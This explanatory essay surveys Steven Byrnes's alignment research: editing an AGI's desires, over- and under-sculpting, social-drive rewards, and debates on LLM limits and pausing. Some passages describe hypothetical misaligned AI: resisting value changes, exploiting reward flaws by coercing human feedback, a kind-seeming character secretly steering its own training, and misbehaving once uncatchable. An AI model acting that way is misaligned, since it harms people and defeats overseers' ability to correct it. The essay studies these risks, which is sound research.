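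Useful sub-goals could also come to rival the goal they serve, since the AI's code does not distinguish means from ends. Byrnes replies that a sub-goal gets less valence than the thing it leads to, so human flourishing should keep the highest valence, though he would settle for it not being crushed entirely. The margin could be small, however. Under the textbook formula with a discount factor of 0.95, a habit that always comes one step before the goal gets 95 percent of the goal's value.

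"Human flourishing" is a loose set of associations that mostly go together in today's world, but they may stop going together as the AI learns more and technology changes the world. The AI might then, for instance, prevent people from turning themselves into something more than human, because the result would no longer resemble *human* flourishing. Byrnes has much less to say about this problem, and in 2023 his answer was to hope for the best.

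He is more confident that the AI wouldn't fool itself into believing that people were already flourishing. It would need a plan to do that, and because a plan is a thought, the AI would judge it by its current values. Similarly, a moon-lover wouldn't respond to the supervillain by brainwashing himself into thinking that the moon is a paper circle taped to his ceiling.

### The paper moon

One commenter replied that people often mistake paper moons for the real one. Some bodybuilders inject synthol, an oil that makes an arm look bigger without adding muscle. People who say they value peace and harmony may avoid every disagreement and end up with less of both. The commenter argued that nobody can value what they can't perceive, so someone who thinks the moon is a paper circle will protect the paper. Correcting them is hard because they judge the correction by values that already count the paper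 as the moon, so they think you are asking them to trade a moon they can protect for a rock out of reach.

Byrnes answered by separating three failures:

- The builders give a high valence to the wrong concept.
- The AI acts on its short-term desires and does badly by its long-term ones.
- The AI has good long-term desires but, through ignorance or confusion, makes choices that don't satisfy them.

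He agreed that the last two happen to people and could happen to this AI, but he saw no human counterpart to the first. If a man wants giant, strange-looking arms, his friends may think him unwise, but his desires haven't failed to match any specification. The commenter thought the distinctions were artificial. If someone buys a burrito, enjoys it and then spends four hours in the bathroom, they could have been short-sighted, been ignorant or wanted the wrong thing. The commenter thought the buyer had a false picture of what they were choosing.

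Byrnes's argument about self-deception holds here, but it depends on the builders having tagged the right concept.

An AI that judges every plan by its current values will resist changes to the concepts those values are based on, just as firmly when the concepts are bad as when they are good.

The argument then turned to whether values should be fixed or allowed to mature. The commenter thought a child who goes off sweets after overeating is discovering what her body needed all along. Byrnes thought her brainstem had just changed what she wants. In people, inborn rewards keep changing desires this way for life, a process he nicknamed a "desire-editing demon". Because he had designed the plan to more or less end this process after the single edit, he thought intuitions about people growing wiser didn't apply to it.

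Byrnes also had a practical reason to focus on what the AI wants now. If it releases a plague today, regretting it tomorrow won't undo the harm. The commenter was less worried, expecting that an AI with conflicting desires would get in its own way, and that one clever enough to destroy humanity would also be clever enough to preserve what it might later value. They also expected any attempt to lock in good values to fail. Byrnes said he wants an AI to accept changes to its desires if they are bad and resist changes if they are good. This is consistent, but it only helps builders who can tell whether their AI's desires are good or bad.

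In his last reply, the commenter insisted that nobody can set human alignment aside, because people who are confused about what they want can't build an AI to provide it. Humans are also the only example of alignment that anyone can study. Byrnes was already spending most of his research time on human social instincts.

### From one edit to a spectrum

In November 2023 Seth Herd, an alignment researcher and coworker of Byrnes, called the plan one of the two most promising alignment plans he knew of. It would add little to the cost of building an AGI, and it would work on any RL system with a "critic", the component that estimates value. It would also use the AI's own understanding to define the goal, so the builders wouldn't have to write a definition. Herd thought the builders could pause training at the right moment because the abilities of deep networks grow fairly predictably.

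Byrnes had found no compelling argument that the plan would fail, but he said it had received very little attention, so the lack of objections was weak evidence. He still put the chance of catastrophe at about 50 percent. He expected the edit to produce only a loose initial alignment, and left open whether that alignment would last in an AI that kept learning and could modify itself.

Byrnes took up that question in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). If rewards keep updating a brain-like AGI's value function long enough, the AI learns to exploit any flaw in the reward function. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the AI might kidnap people's families to force good feedback. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Stopping or limiting the updates is meant to prevent this, but it leads to the opposite problem, under-sculpting, in which nothing corrects the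 AI's desires as its understanding changes.

In 2026 he compared the AI's desires to a boat and the reward function to a radio beacon that the boat steers towards. The beacon is on jagged rocks, so the boat will be wrecked if it keeps steering towards it, but will drift on unpredictable currents if it stops steering.

The 2023 plan is an extreme case of under-sculpting. In the 2025 version, the builders either switch off the updates or, more realistically, ensure that the desire for human flourishing can never fade and that no other desire can become comparably strong. Byrnes had grown more pessimistic about this, mainly because the concept of human flourishing might stop being coherent, a problem he had earlier only hoped would not arise.

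Byrnes now thinks "human flourishing" is a less sturdy concept than it seems. The phrase is largely a synonym for "good". When people ask whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, they consider it from several angles and consult their own inborn reactions. The concept seems to handle new cases well because people apply their whole moral sense to them. An AGI without those reactions would have only the old associations. If these conflicted in a new case, the AGI might form a preference almost at random, or it might become indifferent to people after building new concepts that start with no valence. Byrnes expects such failures to be blatant, but admits that this is a "vibe" without a crisp argument behind it.

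One commenter doubted that this is so different from what people do, since models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions drawn from their training. The commenter also thought that much of morality comes from culture, since for most of history people with ordinary social instincts saw nothing wrong with slavery. Byrnes had anticipated the first point, arguing that an LLM's good answers about science-fiction scenarios don't show that it can handle truly new ones, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The models' performance is evidence that an AI can learn a rich concept of human flourishing, but it is weaker evidence about what happens to that concept after radical changes in technology and understanding.

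### The other kind of plan

In his December 2025 review, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes compared this type of plan, which edits the AGI's desires directly, with a second type, which changes the reward function that produces them. In the second type, researchers would work out how human social instincts operate and build something similar into the AI. Some people turn out wise and kind, which suggests that this could work in principle. Byrnes had come to see the two types as points on one spectrum, and wrote that "the whole spectrum stinks".

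Byrnes's main complaint about editing desires was that it clashes with continuous learning. It also unnerved him that the resulting motivation system would be unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. His biggest concern about the second type was that human social instincts may work only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives among others of similar power.

By 2026 Byrnes was "much more pessimistic" about the first type than the second. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he concentrates on two human drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. This drive alone might produce an AI that straps everyone to a table and drips heroin into them. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that others approve of you, and in people it grows into pride in being honest and helpful. Byrnes hopes that this pride would restrain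 the AI, but he worries that it might collapse if the AI became so powerful that nobody could catch it misbehaving.

Byrnes's favourite version is an AGI with the temperament of a truth-seeking, disagreeable nerd. It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it found. He says that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives look worse.

Byrnes is still undecided about whether an AGI's values should be fixed. An AI whose values keep changing may end up with any values at all, while one whose values are locked in can't improve morally and may break when its understanding of the world changes. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but if he has to choose, he now mostly favours letting values change, as they do in people, and relying on the AGI's own foresight to preserve the ones that matter to it.

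## Why AI could be catastrophic even if language models fall short

Byrnes wrote these plans for an AI that nobody has built, and like many people, he doubts that today's LLMs will ever turn into anything so dangerous. In his question-and-answer post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he argues that such doubts are no reason to stop worrying.

### Six kinds of transformative AI

Byrnes uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that would radically change the world. He thinks it is bound to arrive eventually, because computers will one day be able to run brain-like algorithms. Such an AI could be as insightful as any human and think 100 times faster, and there could be trillions of copies operating trillions of robot bodies. He asks which kind of algorithm will produce transformative AI first, and sorts the possibilities into six categories, A to F.

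Categories A and B are LLMs. Towards the A end, size matters most, so builders need more data and computing power but few new ideas. C is broader, and some systems in it would act enough like goal-directed agents to raise the safety problems researchers discussed before LLMs. D and E differ roughly in whether the system is a deep neural network, the many-layered kind behind most current AI. Brains have neural networks too, but Byrnes doesn't count them as deep. Model-based RL, which he researches, could fall in C, D or E, and he doesn't think the category matters much for safety. He gives F almost no chance.

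An "LLM plateau-ist" expects A and B, and usually C, to stall before they become transformative. A weaker version of this view is that their progress will slow so much that something else becomes transformative first. Some people hold the view for theoretical reasons, believing that LLMs lack something transformative AI needs. Others are unimpressed by current models and expect the world to run out of data or computing power before the models get good enough.

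Byrnes belongs mainly to the theoretical camp. He puts little weight on A, B or C, though he is nervous that C includes many possibilities he has never thought of. As far as he knew in 2023, no other full-time researcher on catastrophic AI risk considered E the most likely. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander pictures AI systems as an evolutionary tree and asks what common ancestor AGI would share with LLMs if it needed a new paradigm. He expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning, which would put it outside E. He considers deep learning a reasonable way to copy the brain's learning onto computer hardware.

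Byrnes declined to argue for his belief that LLMs will stall, because the argument was outside the scope of the post and he thought making it might do harm. His ideas about what powerful AI requires could help someone build it sooner if they are right, and nobody gains from hearing them if they are wrong. This is a coherent reason for silence, but readers can't check his belief without seeing the argument.

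When a commenter asked how well his view had predicted GPT-4, Byrnes said that his forecasting record was "basically nonexistent" and that he had used GPT-4 only for copyediting. One of his reasons for the view was that studying the brain had led him to think an AI needs RL at its core to become dangerously capable, and the LLMs of 2023 used it only as a finishing step. He was less sure that an LLM would have to be the most powerful kind of AI to overthrow humanity. Until the month before, he hadn't really considered that a less powerful kind might be able to.

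### What follows if LLMs stall

Byrnes complains that people confuse "AI may kill everyone" with "AI may kill everyone, and that AI will be an LLM". One of his examples is Venkatesh Rao's essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. Rao concludes that a language model trained on internet data won't be a powerful agent, but that an AI trained with a robot body could be. Byrnes doubts that a literal body is necessary. But if it is, he says, people will obviously build AIs with bodies, and Rao should have gone on to ask whether those would be dangerous.

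His other example is Sarah Constantin's *Why I am not an AI doomer*, which he thinks should have had a different title. Constantin agrees that AGI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that making an AI value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She denies only that this will happen soon and through bigger LLMs.

Byrnes would be slightly less worried if LLMs were enough. A commenter suggested that an unknown algorithm might be easy to control. Byrnes answered that he was comparing LLMs with AIs that rely much more on RL, and that he thinks relying more on RL makes an AI less safe.

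He also denied that a stall in language models would put transformative AI decades away. In April 2023 he was confident only that such AI wouldn't arrive that year and probably wouldn't arrive the next. AI research had changed beyond recognition in the previous 10 or 20 years, and he thought another 10 or 20 would be plenty of time to invent, refine and scale up techniques that didn't yet exist.

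One commenter doubted that the missing ideas could be so important, since many researchers were already looking for better algorithms. Byrnes replied that people can look for an idea without finding it. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for reasoning with uncertain evidence, in 1982, and Byrnes saw no reason why someone couldn't have published it in 1962. He inferred that something remains to be found because RL works very well in brains and poorly in machines, despite decades of effort. The commenter instead expected progress to come from many small improvements, which is how deep learning developed.

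When Byrnes returned to the subject in 2025, a commenter raised the more serious objection that people expect AGI soon only because of LLMs. If LLMs fall short, the commenter saw no reason to expect a better paradigm within 5 or 10 years, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm. Another commenter replied that computing power had only just become cheap enough. By their estimate, a training run with as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, about 3 × 10²³ operations, cost around $200,000 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. They thought this alone justified at most a 25 percent chance of AGI within ten years. Such a chance is enough for Byrnes's argument, because he claims only that nobody can count on having decades.

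He noticed a related inconsistency among people who work on AI risk. Many of them, when asked, gave at least a 50 percent chance to something outside categories A to C, but everything else they said assumed an LLM. He suggested that either they were concentrating on the most urgent scenario, which he considers reasonable, or they didn't really believe their own numbers.

### Whether to pause

In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, led a campaign to pause "giant AI experiments". Byrnes wants transformative AI to come as late as possible, because nobody is ready for it. But he thought a pause in training ever-larger models would probably be good only if transformative AI came from categories A or B. It might be good if transformative AI came from C, and would probably backfire if it came from none of the three.

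His reason is that outside C, the missing piece is better algorithms. He thinks a system the size of GPT-4, or much smaller, would be big enough with the right algorithm. By his calculation, the brain does fewer operations per second than one good graphics chip. He also guesses that scaling competes with the search for better algorithms, so blocking one would speed up the other.

In the comments, Byrnes listed considerations for and against a pause on enormous training runs. A pause could slow the search for algorithms by making LLM assistants worse and leaving AI companies with less profit to reinvest, and some discoveries may require enormous runs. But those runs may also distract from the search. Without them, more kinds of researchers and companies could afford to work at the cutting edge, where they would compete on algorithms alone. Politically, a pause could be good practice for a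 later one, or it could look like a panic over nothing and make the next one harder. He also acknowledged that he might be wrong about the limits of LLMs. On balance he expected a pause to speed up algorithmic progress, but without great confidence.

The commenter Byrnes was answering thought he had missed the main effect of LLMs, which is that even if they never become transformative, they help people code, write and do research faster, and so bring forward whatever comes next. Byrnes put LLM assistants in the same class as PyTorch, a popular library for programming neural networks, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Such tools are useful, but researchers already have plenty of them. The commenter also doubted that a pause would draw many more people into algorithm research. Neither had measurements of how much LLMs speed up research.

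Byrnes proposed that AI researchers keep relevant ideas to themselves and that their managers stop rewarding publication. He noted that companies in most other industries publish far less, and that SpaceX manages without publishing. He expected these changes to gain a little time at most.

### Adding reinforcement learning to LLMs

The month before, a commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* had suggested that OpenAI's recklessness in advancing LLMs might make the world safer, since LLMs looked easier to align than model-based RL. Byrnes agreed that a purely self-supervised LLM would probably be less dangerous, but he thought it would also be too weak to do much harm, for closely related reasons. He would be less confident in the safety of "RL things built out of LLMs" and more confident that they could become capable enough to threaten humanity. He considered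 training on human feedback a very small step in that direction. After further steps, the plan of editing an AI's values might become directly relevant.

The commenter was more hopeful. An LLM plays a character, and the commenter thought that a humanlike character might stay in control of the machinery producing it, because the character would be the only part of the system that understood its situation. For example, it could prepare training data that would keep it in charge. Byrnes answered that the character could itself be pretending. A novel about a kind woman and a novel about a villain who acts kind could be word-for-word identical until page 72. The commenter granted that this might be a very serious problem, and also feared that the first impressive thing LLMs did might be to develop a misaligned AGI of a different kind.

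AI companies have since gone well beyond human feedback by using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains LLMs on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming problems. In June 2026 a reader told Byrnes that his talk of LLMs had become confusing. The reader thought the obvious route to AGI was an LLM trained with RL on a huge variety of tasks, and guessed that RL took up about 20 percent of training computation and might one day take 80 or 95 percent. Byrnes replied that by 2026 the word "LLM" plainly included RLVR, and that he still expected LLMs to fall short. He named Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus as sceptics who would say the same.

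His prediction therefore covers more than it seemed to in 2023, when LLMs owed little of their success to RL. The models have since become much more capable, which supports half of his earlier remark about RL and LLMs. The other half is harder to judge. Early in 2026, Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, told Byrnes that the coding agent Claude Code had become astonishingly capable while remaining friendly and obedient. Byrnes said this was no evidence either way about more powerful future AIs. He thinks LLMs still get most of their ability from imitating people, and that later AIs that get theirs from RL and planning will be ruthless by default. When pressed for a number, he put the chance of doom at 90 percent.

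### What he now says LLMs can't do

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the top of the 2023 post, saying that he basically stands by it but regrets the word "plateau". The chess program Stockfish 18 easily beats Stockfish 17, which easily beats Stockfish 16, but none of them will take over the world. Similarly, LLMs may keep getting better at some things, but he thinks they will always be bad at others that transformative AI needs. They would plateau only in the sense that a chess engine would plateau at 50 percent on a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

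Whether progress in LLMs counts against Byrnes's view depends on what he thinks they can't do. Talking to Liron, he admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how much they can do. He said they fall short at building new ideas on top of other new ideas. An LLM on the verge of inventing schemes, a basic concept of modern algebraic geometry, might succeed, but he doesn't think it could then play with the concept for months and build a field on it. The new knowledge would exist only in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, whereas most of what it knows is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

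Byrnes's extreme example is that humans invented language, science and a worldwide economy without anyone handing them training data. He thinks that millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore, would not do anything comparable. He sees the same human ability in someone who gradually gets a feel for packing groceries.

Liron asked whether a simple addition could fix this, such as a process that takes notes and retrains the model every few days. Byrnes replied that companies had spent billions of dollars on specialised data and training tasks, especially for coding, so people shouldn't assume that other abilities would improve as fast. That doesn't answer the question about retraining. He later said that an AI has to keep updating its weights with good new knowledge, without limit, and that this requires a different paradigm. If someone found a way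 to do this with LLMs, he would expect those LLMs to become less friendly.

Byrnes claimed more specifically in June 2026 that LLMs "are (and will always be) worse than humans" at inventing a new AI paradigm. He expects them to help as PyTorch does, without multiplying the amount of thought that goes into the problem. His estimate of 5 to 25 years, with room for error at both ends, assumes that research continues more or less as usual.

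Several commenters have disputed this point over the years, arguing that LLMs could bring about a catastrophe if they were just good enough to develop their own successor. One argued that a clunky, wasteful LLM system might just manage to develop a better design within a year or two, and knew of no argument that could rule this out in advance. Byrnes says that who invents the next paradigm matters little for the technical problem of aligning it, but he accepts that it affects when the paradigm arrives.

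### The results of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. Most computer scientists take NP-hardness to mean that no fast algorithm exists. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She told him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", using a recursive construction unlike the codes researchers in the area usually use. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help.

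This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that LLMs struggle more the further they get from their training data. He could reply that the proof combines familiar steps in a new way. But Liron had already objected that every proof uses the same few rules, so one can call any proof similar to earlier ones. If a construction that looks alien to a specialist still counts as familiar, his claim predicts very little.

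More results followed in November. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson describes how Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove a generalized form of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

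The Riemann proof also bears on Byrnes's other claim, about building on new ideas. Its code is so long that it could hardly fit in a context window, so the models presumably relied on intermediate results stored in files. In mathematics, then, a library of checked results may partly substitute for the weight updates that Byrnes thinks are necessary. This doesn't show that the models could develop a field of their own for years.

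Mathematics also suits RLVR unusually well, because a proof checker can confirm each answer and people had stated these problems precisely long before. But nobody can write down in advance what a new AI paradigm should look like. Researchers can test a proposed paradigm by training a system and measuring how it does, but each test may take a lot of time and computing power.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight open-ended AI research problems, comes closer to the work Byrnes has in mind. A model designs experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results and decides what to try next. The model must stop after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in all. Its score depends on how much computing its experiments need to match a human expert. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared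 the model with the best attempt on each.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these best attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much to run. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores showed no such acceleration.

Byrnes's comparison with PyTorch now looks much too weak, because PyTorch doesn't design experiments, let alone better than an expert. He could still be right that LLMs are worse than people at inventing a paradigm. Sherburn's definition of research taste includes choosing interesting problems, but TasteVal supplies the problem and tests only the later steps. Someone looking for a new paradigm has to decide which problem is worth years of work, and neither TasteVal nor the mathematical proofs tested that ability.

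The results weaken the assumption behind Byrnes's timelines, which is that research will carry on as usual. If LLMs let researchers get more out of each hour of experimental computing, the shorter end of his range becomes more likely. The results also strengthen the 2023 commenter's case for a pause, since better LLMs would now do more to speed up the search for algorithms. But a pause that began now would leave researchers with models that already design good experiments, and they could use those models during the pause to look for the algorithm Byrnes fears. The results don't affect his argument that a stall in LLMs wouldn't make AI safe, because that argument doesn't depend on whether LLMs stall.
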